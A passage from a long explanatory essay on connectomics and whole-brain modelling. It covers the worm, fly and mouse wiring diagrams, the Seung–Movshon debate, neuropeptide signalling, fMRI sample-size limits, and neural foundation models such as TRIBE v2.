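The method works only on dead tissue. Technicians preserve the brain's structure with chemicals and stain its membranes with a heavy metal such as osmium. A machine cuts the brain into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and an electron microscope photographs each slice. Software lines up the images and follows every neuron from one slice to the next. People then check the result, because the thinnest branches are less than 100 nanometres across, and one torn or misaligned slice can make the software end a branch too early or join it to the wrong cell.

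In the 1970s and 1980s, Brenner's colleagues in Cambridge traced the worm's neurons by eye. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, describe researchers marking neurons with felt-tip pens on printed images, work that took about a decade. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this first connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 prices, or about $5 million for the whole worm. They estimate roughly $100 per neuron for recent maps of larval zebrafish. The cost fell mainly because microscopes became faster and software took over most of the tracing.

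Correcting the software's mistakes is still slow. The map of the male fly's nervous system took 44 person-years of work, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). At 2,000 hours a year, that is about half an hour for each of the fly's 166,700 neurons.

### The quarrel over the worm's diagram

By 2012 the worm's diagram was 26 years old, and neuroscientists disagreed about what it had achieved. Sebastian Seung, then at MIT, wanted to map much larger brains. He thought that memories lie in the pattern of connections between neurons and that schizophrenia and autism may be faults in the wiring. In a popular talk, he compared the connectome to a riverbed and neural activity to the water that runs along it and, over a long time, reshapes it (discussed in NeuroDojo, 2012).

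Anthony Movshon, who studies vision at New York University, debated Seung at Columbia University on 2 April that year. National Geographic's *The Great Brain Debate* (2012), which announced the event, compared a connectome to a genome on the grounds that neither explains much by itself.

According to Hutton's *Brain Brawl*, Movshon argued that a connectome records the finest details of one individual, whereas the big questions concern patterns of wiring and activity that different brains share. He also doubted that anyone could work out from a list of connections what computation they carry out. He cited Todd Sacktor's work on the molecules that may maintain memories, which a wiring diagram would not reveal.

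His best evidence was the worm. Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* quotes him as saying that the worm's connectome "by itself has not explained anything". Worm researchers objected. In the 1980s, Martin Chalfie had used the wiring diagram to find out why a worm backs away from a touch on the head and moves forward after a touch on the tail. The diagram suggested which neurons pass the signal on, and when he killed them with a laser, the responses failed as he had predicted. Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University said her laboratory looked at the diagram before every experiment.

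But Chalfie's circuit also illustrates Movshon's point. The touch-sensitive neurons in the tail make 31 synapses onto 11 classes of neuron. Only one of those classes is essential for the response, and it receives four of the 31 synapses, so guessing the circuit from synapse counts would have given the wrong answer.

Seung suggested that the worm might be a special case, partly because its neurons are hard to record from. NeuroDojo's *Brainbrawl round-up* (2012) reports that Carl Zimmer, a science writer and one of the moderators, replied that recording should not matter if the wiring determines the function. The same post offers a better example for Seung's side, the eye of the horseshoe crab. Its light-sensing cells are all of one type, so any difference in what they do comes largely from their connections. Haldan Hartline found that neighbouring cells inhibit one another, which sharpens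 the edges the crab sees. Wiring probably explains less in a brain with thousands of types of neuron than in this eye.

### One diagram, several circuits

Bargmann defended the worm's connectome but opposed a crash programme to map bigger brains, because she thought biologists were not yet good enough at reading the maps. She explained in *Beyond the connectome* (2012) that the maps are hard to read because each one contains several circuits, and neuromodulators select which are active at any given time.

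Nobody can tell from the worm's wiring diagram whether a particular worm will approach or avoid one of its own pheromones. A sensory neuron called ADL detects the pheromone. ADL has chemical synapses onto several neurons that make the worm avoid the pheromone, and electrical gap junctions with a neuron called RMG, which draws the worm towards other worms. The diagram includes both routes, but a receptor for a neuropeptide (a small protein-like signalling molecule) can effectively silence the one through RMG.

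Eve Marder reached a similar view from work on the crustacean stomach in *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012). Neuromodulators can switch a neuron from the pyloric rhythm to a second rhythm, which moves the stomach's teeth, without changing any connections. In her view, the connectome supplies a minimal structure, and the chemistry determines which circuit an animal has.

That is an argument for the measurement claim. Movshon's position was closer to Marr's. In his abstract for a second debate four years later, the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *CNS 2016 Debate* (2016), he preferred models of what a neural computation is for to "the minutiae of its implementation". His opponent, Moritz Helmstaedter of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research, replied that theorists already had many models of the cortex, and that recordings of neural activity could clearly rule out only a few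 of them. He thought the wiring might be the missing evidence.

### Stimulating the worm one neuron at a time

The worm was still the best animal for settling the question, because its connectome was complete and its neurons were few enough to test individually. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues at Princeton engineered worms in which every neuron made two proteins, one that responds to purple light and one that glows when the neuron's calcium rises, a sign of activity. They used coloured labels to identify each neuron. They held a worm still, aimed a beam about as wide as a neuron at one cell for a fraction of a second, watched the rest of the head for 30 seconds and moved on to the next cell. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

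In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Directly connected pairs were the most likely to pass, and the chance fell with each extra step between the neurons, so the diagram was informative. But many directly connected pairs reliably showed no response, and some neurons responded strongly to others that had almost no wired route to them.

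Counting synapses would be an unfair test, because a signal can also arrive through intermediate neurons. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They set the strength of each connection from the anatomy, used gene expression to estimate whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, stimulated the model's neurons one by one, and compared the responses with the real ones. They scored the match as

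R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average response).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that gives the average response for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0. When the team let a computer choose the best strength and sign for every existing connection, the score improved but stayed poor.

The team suspected that some signals were bypassing the synapses. Neurons release neuropeptides, and transmitters such as serotonin and dopamine, from packets called dense-core vesicles, and these molecules can drift to cells some distance away. The team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed for this release. Signaling in the mutants matched the wiring diagram somewhat better than it did in normal worms, though still poorly.

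The clearest case was a neuron called RID. It has only a few, weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would not affect three other types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB. In normal worms all three responded strongly, but in the mutants the responses shrank or disappeared. All three types make receptors for peptides that RID releases, and the shortest wired routes to them depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four worm connectomes.

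The team found 53 pairs of neurons that communicated in normal worms but not in the mutants, and probably missed others. Some signals that depended on these vesicles arrived in less than a second, which was surprising because neuroscientists usually think of neuropeptides as slowly changing a circuit's overall state.

The experiment had weaknesses. The engineered worms crawled at no more than about a fifth of normal speed even before anyone immobilised them. The simulation's assumptions about timing may also have been wrong. Randi and colleagues point out that drifting molecules may suit an animal a millimetre long better than a mammal, whose larger brain could limit their speed and reach.

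The wiring diagram was much more useful for predicting activity in a later model from the same laboratory. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* (2024) describes a network that has connections only where the worm has synapses. The modellers fitted the strengths of these connections to the stimulation recordings, then predicted responses in worms they had left out. The predictions agreed with the measurements 92% as well as repeated measurements agreed with each other. Shuffling the connections made the predictions much worse, and adding connections that the diagram lacks did not improve them.

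The peptides may still be important, because a fitted model can imitate a peptide signal from RID by making an indirect route through other neurons stronger than its synapses really are. A model that does this should make poor predictions for the mutant worms. The result still counts against Movshon's strongest statement, because the true diagram held information about the worm's responses that a shuffled one did not.

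It also complicates the measurement claim, because the modellers needed the connection strengths as well as the wiring, but obtained them by recording activity rather than counting receptors. Molecular measurements become necessary when nobody can stimulate the neurons, which is probably the situation for most of a mammal's brain. Even for the worm, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) still describes the exact relation between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved, although it notes that the worm's most connected neurons help to predict how activity across the brain is correlated.

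### A second network made of peptides

Randi and colleagues found individual signals outside the synapses. Other biologists have tried to map all the routes such signals could take. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016), in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, mapped the worm's likely routes for monoamines, the group that includes serotonin and dopamine, and for some of its peptides. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, produced a much fuller draft map of the peptide routes.

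The team drew a connection from one neuron to another if the first made a peptide, the second made a receptor for it, and the peptide could plausibly travel between them. They matched peptides to receptors using a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 combinations and kept the matches that worked at low concentrations, which left 92 pairs of peptide gene and receptor gene. They used measurements of RNA in single neurons to find which neurons made each peptide and receptor, and checked a sample of the genes in living worms with fluorescent labels.

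The hardest question was how far a peptide travels. The strictest of the four possibilities the team considered was that a peptide reaches only neurons touching the one that released it. If so, no neuron should make a receptor for a peptide that cannot reach it. The team tested this with peptides and receptors that have no other partners, and 21 of the 23 receptors appeared in at least one neuron that touched none of those releasing the peptide. They therefore assumed in one version of the map that peptides travel throughout a bundle of nerve fibres, and in another that they travel throughout a region such as the head.

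Even the version of the peptide network limited to bundles contained 34% of all the connections that could exist between the worm's neurons, compared with 2.5% for the synaptic network. Only about 5% of the peptide connections ran between neurons that also had a chemical synapse. Some neurons that look peripheral in the wiring diagram were hubs in the peptide network, and several of those release no ordinary transmitter. The two CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, but a worm dies without them. They have many incoming and outgoing connections in the peptide network.

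This is a map of possible signals. It does not record how much peptide a neuron releases, or when, or how many receptors the other neuron has. One neuron could influence the other by peptide in a third of all possible pairs, whereas Randi and colleagues confirmed 53 pairs that seemed to depend on such signals alone. Their strict test surely missed many pairs, and it could not detect effects that took longer than 30 seconds to appear, but most of the possible routes may do little at any one moment.

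The peptide map is some of the best evidence that understanding the brain requires knowing about genes and proteins. No microscope image could have produced it, and it depended on knowing the worm's genes and which receptors its peptides activate. But it required far less than the whole genome, since its 92 peptide-receptor pairs involve only about a hundred of the worm's roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes. The team needed to know which neurons use those genes, but not how the proteins fold.

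### The female fly and the male fly

In October 2024 FlyWire, a consortium led largely from Princeton, published a wiring diagram of the whole brain of an adult female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Seung, who had moved to Princeton, was one of the consortium's leaders. Hundreds of scientists and volunteers had spent five years online correcting the software's tracing of the neurons.

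Seung made one of the map's first discoveries, about a type of neuron in the fly's visual system called Dm3. Kyllmann and Keesey recount that anatomists had thought its branches were scattered at random. When the consortium's members sorted neurons by their connections, Dm3 split into three types, and the branches of each ran along one axis of the eye's hexagonal grid. A neuron that collects signals from a row of points should respond best to a line or edge along that row. Seung predicted from the wiring that these neurons, together with three other types they connect with, help the fly see shapes. Other researchers later confirmed the prediction for Dm3 by recording from these neurons in living flies.

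This is probably the best answer anyone has given to Movshon. He could reply that he had made an exception for circuits like the retina, which physiologists already knew a great deal about, and the fly's visual system is another such circuit. It repeats the same small column hundreds of times, and earlier recordings had shown what many of its cells respond to.

A second case, from deeper in the brain, fits his exception less well. The wiring diagram revealed two mirror-image types of neuron, TuTuA1 and TuTuA2. Each takes input from one of two visual channels for fly-sized objects and inhibits the other channel, so the pair looked like a switch. Neurons involved in aggression connect to it, which suggested that an angry fly would see such objects differently from a calm one. Experimenters then used light to trigger aggression and found that the behaviour depended on the switch. Researchers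 could find the mechanism in the diagram, but they couldn't tell from it whether the fly had been angry.

The male map followed in September 2026. Greg Jefferis's group, at the Cambridge laboratory where Brenner had started the worm project, co-led the work. The map covers 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord, with the neck connection between them intact, and sorts them into 11,710 types.

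Male and female flies behave very differently, particularly in courtship and fighting, and geneticists had long known that two genes, *fruitless* and *doublesex*, are largely responsible. Comparing the wiring diagrams of the two sexes showed that their sensory and motor neurons are mostly the same, but just under 5% of the male's brain neurons exist only in males or have a different form in females. These neurons are mainly in regions that control decisions, and they make so many connections that 12% of the male's neurons are wired differently. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology describes the neurons in that 5% as hubs that reroute the same sensory information into different behaviour.

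Many of the cells express *fruitless* or *doublesex*, so here biologists can trace the kind of path from gene to wiring that Brenner hoped for. They had studied the two genes for decades, but mostly one cell type at a time, and could not see how far the effects spread until they had wiring diagrams of both sexes.

A map that includes the nerve cord can also link the eyes to the legs. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2025) describes such a map, made from a second female. Researchers used it with two other fly maps to trace the inputs of a visual neuron called LT52, and found that it receives signals from the front legs. LT52 connects to neurons that steer the fly towards moving objects, and probably inhibits them. The researchers hypothesize that this stops a grooming fly from chasing its own leg. Recordings show that LT52 responds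 to the fly's own movements, but the researchers have not yet silenced it to see whether the fly turns.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse

In 2012 Seung hoped to map one cubic millimetre of mouse brain in his lifetime. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium, which included his group and the Allen Institute, published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. The volume contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, several times as many synapses as the female fly's brain. Software detected the synapses, and people have corrected the reconstructions of only a small fraction of the neurons.

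One of the accompanying studies, by Casey Schneider-Mizell and colleagues, examined inhibition in a column of 1,352 cells spanning all the layers of the cortex. They found that many inhibitory neurons connected more to one group of excitatory neurons than to another, even when the two groups were intermixed. Anatomists had often supposed that an inhibitory neuron connects to more or less any suitable cell within reach. The study also found inhibitory cells that specialise in inhibiting other inhibitory cells.

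This matters for attempts to build a cortex from rules, such as Markram's rat cortex. The program behind it relied on which branches came close together, and such a rule will miss any preference that does not follow from the branches' shapes and positions. Another MICrONS group, which had recorded the same neurons in the living mouse, found that excitatory neurons with similar responses connect more often than would be expected from the closeness of their branches.

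Larger maps are in progress. Several groups have imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, which has roughly 100,000 neurons. When Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field in September 2025, software had finished the tracing and people were correcting it. Work on human tissue is further behind. In a sample of about one cubic millimetre, people had fully corrected the tracing of 104 of the roughly 16,000 identified neurons.

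A complete mouse brain is a much bigger job. Current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of it. The whole brain has about 70 million neurons, and *Q&A — Neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman* (Knowable Magazine, 2022) reported a hope of mapping it within the next decade. At the zebrafish price of $100 per neuron, that would cost $7 billion. The cost could be higher, because a mouse's neurons are longer and more branched than a young fish's, or much lower if software keeps improving. The images would fill about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes), though the best compression might reduce that more than a hundredfold.

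### What an electron microscope misses

Electron micrographs show membranes and vesicles clearly but very few proteins. A connectome can therefore show the number and size of the contacts between two neurons without showing which receptors are at those contacts or which ion channels are along the branches. Most maps also leave out gap junctions, which are hard to see.

Some of the missing chemistry can be predicted from the images. For the fly, Jan Funke's group at the Janelia Research Campus trained a program to recognise from a synapse's appearance which of six transmitters it releases. The program was right for 87% of individual synapses, and for 94% of neurons when it combined the results from each neuron's synapses. FlyWire used these predictions, so nobody had to measure the transmitter in every cell.

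But whether a connection excites or inhibits also depends on the receiving cell's receptors and on what else the sending neuron releases. Glutamate excites most neurons in a mammal's brain and inhibits many in a fly's, because the receptors differ. Randi and colleagues describe a connection in the worm, from a neuron called AFD to one called AIY, through which glutamate can inhibit AIY. The overall effect is to excite AIY, because AFD also releases a peptide. A model based only on the wiring and the glutamate receptor would wrongly predict inhibition.

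A connectome also records one animal at one moment, so it cannot show how synapses change as the animal learns or what a neuron does in different states. *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (Atanas, Kim et al., 2023) reports recordings from behaving worms in which some identified neurons changed which features of behaviour they represented when the worm's state changed. Individuals differ too, and researchers have complete maps of only about ten worms and a handful of flies.

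One remedy is to combine a wiring diagram with a separate catalogue of gene expression, as Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues did. McKim et al. (2026), in *Synaptic connectome of a neurosecretory network in the Drosophila brain*, did the same for the fly cells that release hormones, and their predictions about which cells signal to which can now be tested. This works well in small animals, where a given neuron can be recognised from one individual to the next. Mouse neurons can't be matched this way, so a catalogue can supply only what is typical of a cell type. Golowasch and colleagues showed with bursting neurons that averages can mislead.

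Researchers can instead image the proteins and the wiring in the same tissue. Ordinary light microscopes can do this with fluorescent labels, but they blur anything smaller than about 300 nanometres, so neighbouring branches run together. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a gel, attach its proteins to the gel and add water. The gel swells evenly and pulls the proteins apart. If it swells 16-fold in each direction, details that were 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, which is far enough for a light microscope to separate them. In 2025 Johann Danzl's group in Austria used this method to trace the neurons in a small block of mouse cortex and label particular proteins at their synapses.

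Expansion may also help with proofreading. In barcoding, each neuron makes its own random mixture of marker proteins. If the software loses a branch and finds it again further on, it can match the two pieces by their mixtures. Zanichelli and colleagues regard barcoding as a proof of concept so far. Laboratories have imaged whole mouse brains with expansion far faster than an electron microscope could, but at a resolution too low to trace every connection.

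Each protein still needs its own label, the difficulty Brenner described in 2010. Researchers can apply only a limited number of labels to one piece of tissue, so they must choose in advance which proteins to look for. For the worm's peptides, the list had about a hundred genes, and nobody yet knows how long it would be for a mouse.

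## 2013 to 2026: recording and scanning whole brains

To find out what the neurons in a wiring diagram do, researchers have to record from living brains. Since 2013 they have been able to record the activity of most of the neurons in a small fish at once. In people they use scanners, which cover the whole brain but combine the signals of many thousands of neurons. Engineers have trained large artificial neural networks on such recordings that predict brain activity without any information about genes or proteins.

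### What one data point covers

A neuron's pulse, or spike, lasts about a thousandth of a second. An electrode can register every spike, but only from nearby cells, and the largest recordings of this kind include several thousand neurons.

Calcium imaging records many more neurons but times their spikes less precisely. It relies on the calcium that flows into a neuron when it fires. Biologists built a protein called GCaMP by joining a fluorescent protein from a jellyfish to calmodulin, the protein that binds calcium at a strengthening synapse. GCaMP glows more brightly when calcium binds to it, so a microscope can film neural activity in an animal engineered to make it. The glow fades slowly, so several quick spikes merge into one bump in the recording. Designing GCaMP required knowing what calmodulin does, so calcium imaging depended on protein research. But a physiologist can use GCaMP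 while knowing very little about the neuron's other proteins.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks neural activity indirectly, through oxygen in the blood. When neurons become more active, nearby vessels deliver more oxygen than the neurons use. Blood that carries oxygen disturbs the scanner's magnetic field less than blood that has given it up, so the signal rises slightly, peaking about five seconds after the neurons fire. The scanner produces one number for each small block of brain. A block two millimetres on each side would contain about 130,000 neurons at the density of the human sample that researchers are now tracing, which has about 16,000 per cubic millimetre. If half of those neurons fired more and half fired less, the number might not change.

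| Recording | Neurons per data point | Time between data points |
|---|---|---|
| Electrode beside a neuron | 1 | Less than 0.1 milliseconds |
| Calcium imaging of a whole larval zebrafish brain | 1 | About 1 second |
| fMRI, blocks 2 mm wide | About 130,000 | 0.7 seconds, blurred over several seconds by the blood |
| fMRI in a stronger magnet, blocks 1.6 mm wide | About 65,000 | 1 second, blurred in the same way |

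No method yet records every spike of every neuron in any whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues set the threshold at recording more than 90% of the neurons at once, and found that nobody had reached it in any organism. They say that tracking neuromodulators and neuropeptides across a brain is even harder.

### Forecasting a fish

The larval zebrafish is transparent, so a microscope can film its brain while the fish is alive. In 2013 Misha Ahrens, Philipp Keller and colleagues at the Janelia Research Campus swept a thin sheet of laser light through a larva's brain and photographed each layer as it lit up. They recorded the activity of more than 80% of the neurons about once every 1.3 seconds. They found a group of neurons in the hindbrain whose left and right halves took turns being active, in a slow rhythm that recording a few cells at a time would not have revealed.

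Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) turned a recording of this kind into a forecasting benchmark, *ZAPBench*. They held a six-day-old fish's head in place, left its tail free and projected moving patterns beneath it. When stripes drifted forward, the fish swam as if against a current, and a computer adjusted the stripes according to how hard the fish swam. Over two hours and nine such conditions, the team recorded 71,721 neurons every 914 milliseconds, for a total of about 565 million data points.

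A model in the contest sees either the last four frames, less than four seconds, or the last 256, about four minutes. It then has to predict every neuron's activity for the next 32 frames, or 29 seconds. The score is the mean absolute error,

MAE = average of |predicted activity − recorded activity|,

taken over all the neurons and calculated separately for each step into the future.

Two simple rules serve as baselines. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average, and the other predicts that it will respond as it usually does to whatever the fish is seeing. The trained models generally beat both rules, but Lueckmann and colleagues say there is room for improvement. It is hard to tell how much, because nobody knows how small the error could get. The fish did not see the same thing often enough for anyone to measure how much its neurons vary by chance.

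Several models predicted each neuron's activity from its own past alone, and models that could also use the other 71,720 neurons did not do significantly better. *Forecasting Whole-Brain Neuronal Activity from Volumetric Video* (Immer, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the exception, a model that worked directly on the film instead of on a list of brightness values. Activity elsewhere in the brain consistently improved its predictions, mainly when it was given only four frames.

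Zebrafish neurons may still have large effects on one another. A signal crosses a synapse in a few milliseconds, so most of one neuron's effect on the next is probably over before the microscope takes another picture. Much of the remaining activity changes slowly, and a neuron's own recent activity predicts slow changes well. A model can therefore do fairly well in this contest while learning little about the circuit. Researchers have since imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope, and its wiring diagram will allow a better test once people finish correcting it.

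### How many people a scan study needs

The best-known effort to scan many human brains is the Human Connectome Project, which the US National Institutes of Health began funding in 2010. Its main study scanned about 1,200 healthy adults aged 22 to 35, many of them twins or siblings, for around an hour at rest and another hour while they did tasks. The scans trace bundles of many thousands of fibres and show which regions tend to be active together, but they can't detect synapses, so the project's connectome is far less detailed than the fly's or the worm's. In 2016, Matthew Glasser, David Van Essen and colleagues used the data to divide each half of the cortex into 180 areas, 97 of them previously undescribed.

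Many researchers also hoped scans would explain why people differ in intelligence, personality or mental health. In 2022, Scott Marek, Nico Dosenbach and colleagues tested this by correlating features of each person's brain with traits such as cognitive ability. They used three large datasets, including the Human Connectome Project, with nearly 50,000 people in total. The typical correlation was about 0.01. The strongest 1% were above 0.06, and the largest that held up in a second sample was 0.16.

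The consequences follow from a standard calculation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual threshold for significance, a study needs roughly

n = (2.8 / r)²

people. For r = 0.16 that is about 300, and for r = 0.06 about 2,200. A study that tests hundreds of thousands of correlations also needs a much stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, which raises the second figure to more than 10,000. The typical published study had about 25 people. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to count as significant, so any true effect of 0.06 that got into print must have looked more than six times its real size.

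Marek's finding applies to studies of differences between people, not to studies of how a brain responds. A handful of volunteers is enough to find the region that responds to faces, because the effect within each person is large. Combining many features of a scan predicts traits better than using any single feature. In 2025 Thomas Yeo's group in Singapore reported that longer scans can partly make up for fewer people, and that about 30 minutes per person gives the best value for money.

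These scanning results resemble those of the genetic studies of schizophrenia and schooling, in which thousands of variants each had a tiny effect. In both cases researchers compared people using data that leave out most of how a brain works, and they found many weak associations without a mechanism to explain them. Scans measure something much closer to behaviour than genes are, but the associations were still weak.

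### Adding receptors to the model

Researchers can also use scans to test whether chemistry improves a prediction. In positron emission tomography, a volunteer receives a weakly radioactive substance that binds to one kind of receptor, and a scanner shows where it collects. In 2022, Justine Hansen, Bratislav Misic and colleagues in Montreal combined such scans from more than 1,200 people into maps of 19 receptors and transporters, the proteins that clear transmitters away. Areas of cortex with similar mixtures of these proteins tended to be active together.

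A correlation like that could have many causes. Gustavo Deco, Morten Kringelbach and colleagues had run a stricter test in 2018, using the drug LSD, which acts largely through one serotonin receptor, called 2A. They built a model of 90 brain regions, connected by the fibre bundles seen in scans, and adjusted it until its activity resembled that of volunteers who had taken a placebo. Then, changing nothing else, they made each region more responsive to its inputs in proportion to how many 2A receptors it had. They set the overall size of the change with a single number fitted to the scans.

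The model's activity then resembled that of the same volunteers on LSD. The match was worse when the team shuffled the receptor map among the regions, or replaced it with maps of other serotonin receptors or of the serotonin transporter. All these versions had the same number of adjustable parameters, so the better match must have come from information in the 2A map.

This is good evidence for the measurement claim at a very coarse scale, because the modellers could account for the drug's effects using the amount of one protein in each region. But the model matched only broad patterns of activity averaged over a group of people, so it cannot show how much chemistry is needed to predict a single neuron or a single patient.

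### Networks that learn from recordings alone

Other modellers leave the chemistry out entirely. They present pictures, films or sounds to an animal or a person, record the brain's response, and train a large artificial neural network to predict that response from what the subject saw or heard. People often call such a network a digital twin, or a foundation model if it has learned from many individuals and can adapt to new ones.

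The best-known example in animals is the mouse model that Serre and Pavlick discussed, which comes from Andreas Tolias's laboratory. Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* explains that researchers recorded from the visual cortex of mice while they watched action films. Eight mice supplied more than 900 minutes of calcium recordings. The trained network needs a little more training for each new mouse, but none for unfamiliar kinds of image such as moving dots, which earlier models handled badly. Neuroscience News' *Digital Mouse Brain Twin Offers New Window Into Neural Function* adds that the network could infer anatomical features of each neuron. The team checked those inferences against the MICrONS map.

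The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* reports that researchers can now tell as many as 11 types of excitatory cell apart fairly well from the way a neural foundation model represents their activity. If a neuron's activity reveals its type, and a catalogue lists the proteins typical of that type, then a modeller may be able to estimate some molecular quantities without measuring them directly. But the estimates would be averages for the type, which can mislead.

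The same essay offers an explanation of why the networks can generalise. Neurons in many areas work in groups, and a group's patterns of activity are similar in different animals doing the same task. A network can learn these patterns from many animals and then only has to learn how a new animal's neurons take part in them. This is plausible for mice watching films, but in the zebrafish contest, Immer and colleagues gave their model ten times as much data from other fish and it did no better. Perhaps the fish recordings are too slow for the shared patterns to matter, or perhaps forecasting the brain's own activity is a different task from predicting its response to a picture.

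In March 2026, Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* announced a network trained on fMRI scans of more than 700 volunteers as they saw or heard images, films, podcasts and text. Its predecessor, which won the Algonauts contest in 2025, was trained on only four. The new version predicts brain responses for people, languages and tasks that were not in its training data. Much of its predictive power comes from existing AI models of video, sound and language, which convert a film into numbers that the network then relates to brain activity.

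The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it* reports that TRIBE v2's predictions had a correlation of about 0.4 with a group's average response on the cleanest recordings, which came from the Human Connectome Project's stronger scanner. Squaring that gives 0.16, so the predictions account for roughly a sixth of the variation. The figure is low partly because scans are noisy, and TRIBE v2 still predicted a group's average response better than most individual members' scans did. Researchers also repeated some classic experiments on TRIBE v2 instead of a person. When they fed it faces, places and written words, the predicted activity rose in roughly the regions that respond to those things in real brains.

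TRIBE v2 could in principle have identified unknown brain regions, but these experiments only recovered known ones. It would be more impressive if the model predicted something new and a scan then confirmed it.

Stanford University announced the most ambitious project of this kind, the Digital Brain Project, on 2 November 2026. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that the team hopes to collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years, or 140 hours each. Private donors are funding the project, but Stanford has not disclosed the amount. Nine days after the announcement, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reported that the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants, so there are no accuracy results yet.

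The volunteers will do the same tasks in two machines. An fMRI scanner with a very strong magnet can locate activity to about a millimetre but times it badly. A helmet that measures the faint magnetic fields of the brain's electrical currents can follow changes from one millisecond to the next but can only roughly locate their source. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that a network trained to match both recordings and the volunteers' behaviour will produce a picture of brain activity sharper than either recording and "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings".

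That is a hypothesis, and there is good reason to doubt its strong form. Inferring the underlying activity from two blurred measurements is an inverse problem of the kind Brenner warned about. Many different patterns of activity among 16,000 neurons can produce the same signal from a cubic millimetre, so matching the signal does not show which pattern occurred. The team can rule out some patterns by adding data, and it might infer the activity of whole groups of neurons well enough. To check the claim, it would need recordings from inside human brains, which surgeons sometimes make in patients with epilepsy.

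The number of volunteers suits the project's immediate aim of predicting how a brain responds, because those effects are large within each person. The institute also hopes that the model will eventually help to identify meaningful differences between patients, but Marek's results suggest that this will take far more than a hundred people.

### Brunton, Mineault and the value of prediction

On 11 November 2026 *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Bing Wen Brunton, of the University of Washington, and Patrick Mineault, who led the 2024 review *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), one question was whether a model's accurate predictions bring researchers any closer to an explanation of the brain. The other was whether that explanation has to include the body.

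Mineault's review had already proposed a way to get from prediction to explanation. Researchers would record from a sensory system on a large scale, train a network to imitate it, and then analyze how the network works. The best argument for this approach is that the network is far easier to study than the brain, because an experimenter can show it a million images overnight, silence any part of it and read every internal value. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, similarly recommends perturbing AI models as biologists perturb worms and flies, even though nobody built the models to explain the brain.

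Neurons in the visual cortex differ in which features and which part of the scene they respond to. Tolias's group used its predictive network of the mouse visual cortex to separate these two properties for thousands of neurons, which would have taken impossibly long in a living mouse, and compared the results with the MICrONS wiring. At this fine scale, neurons were more likely to connect if they preferred similar features, but not if they responded to the same part of the scene. This is a general statement about how the cortex is wired, short enough to remember, and the researchers needed the network to find it.

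Others argue that a network with millions of parameters is no easier to understand than what it imitates. Ellie Pavlick, who with Thomas Serre had compared such models to Ptolemy's epicycles, told The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026) that "you can't explain one black box with another black box." The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* makes the point using the four-variable equations for the spike that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. The equations both predict the spike's shape and explain it. Sodium rushes in, potassium flows out more slowly, and the difference in timing produces the pulse. A person can hold that explanation in mind and reason from it to cases nobody has measured.

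Hodgkin and Huxley's work is also evidence against the claim that proteins have to come first. They worked out their equations for the action potential more than thirty years before anyone sequenced the gene for a sodium channel. They did need to measure how the membrane's conductance changed with voltage, so their success fits the measurement claim well.

*How Neural is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2025) studied the mouse model's units the way a physiologist studies cells, through their responses to simple moving patterns. One middle stage, which feeds its output back into itself, separated the patterns in a way that looked biologically plausible. The final stage reached its high accuracy through many specialised feature maps that did not resemble how the brain works. So an accurate network can resemble the brain in only some of its parts, and its accuracy does not show which ones.

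A related experiment suggests a better way to score models. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* compared leading models that appeared to predict neural activity equally well. Researchers used each model to design images that should push a neuron's firing to a chosen level, then recorded neural responses while monkeys viewed the images. Some models controlled firing better than others. Controlling a neuron is a harder test than predicting its response to ordinary pictures, because a model that relies on an accidental regularity in those pictures will fail once the experimenter removes it.

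These networks don't include the brain's chemistry. TRIBE v2 takes in films, sounds and text, so a researcher can't enter a dose of LSD. It could learn the drug's effects only from scans of people who had taken it. Deco's model is much cruder and would be useless at predicting a response to a film, but it includes receptors, so researchers can use it to simulate what happens when a drug acts on them. That is a serious advantage for treating patients.

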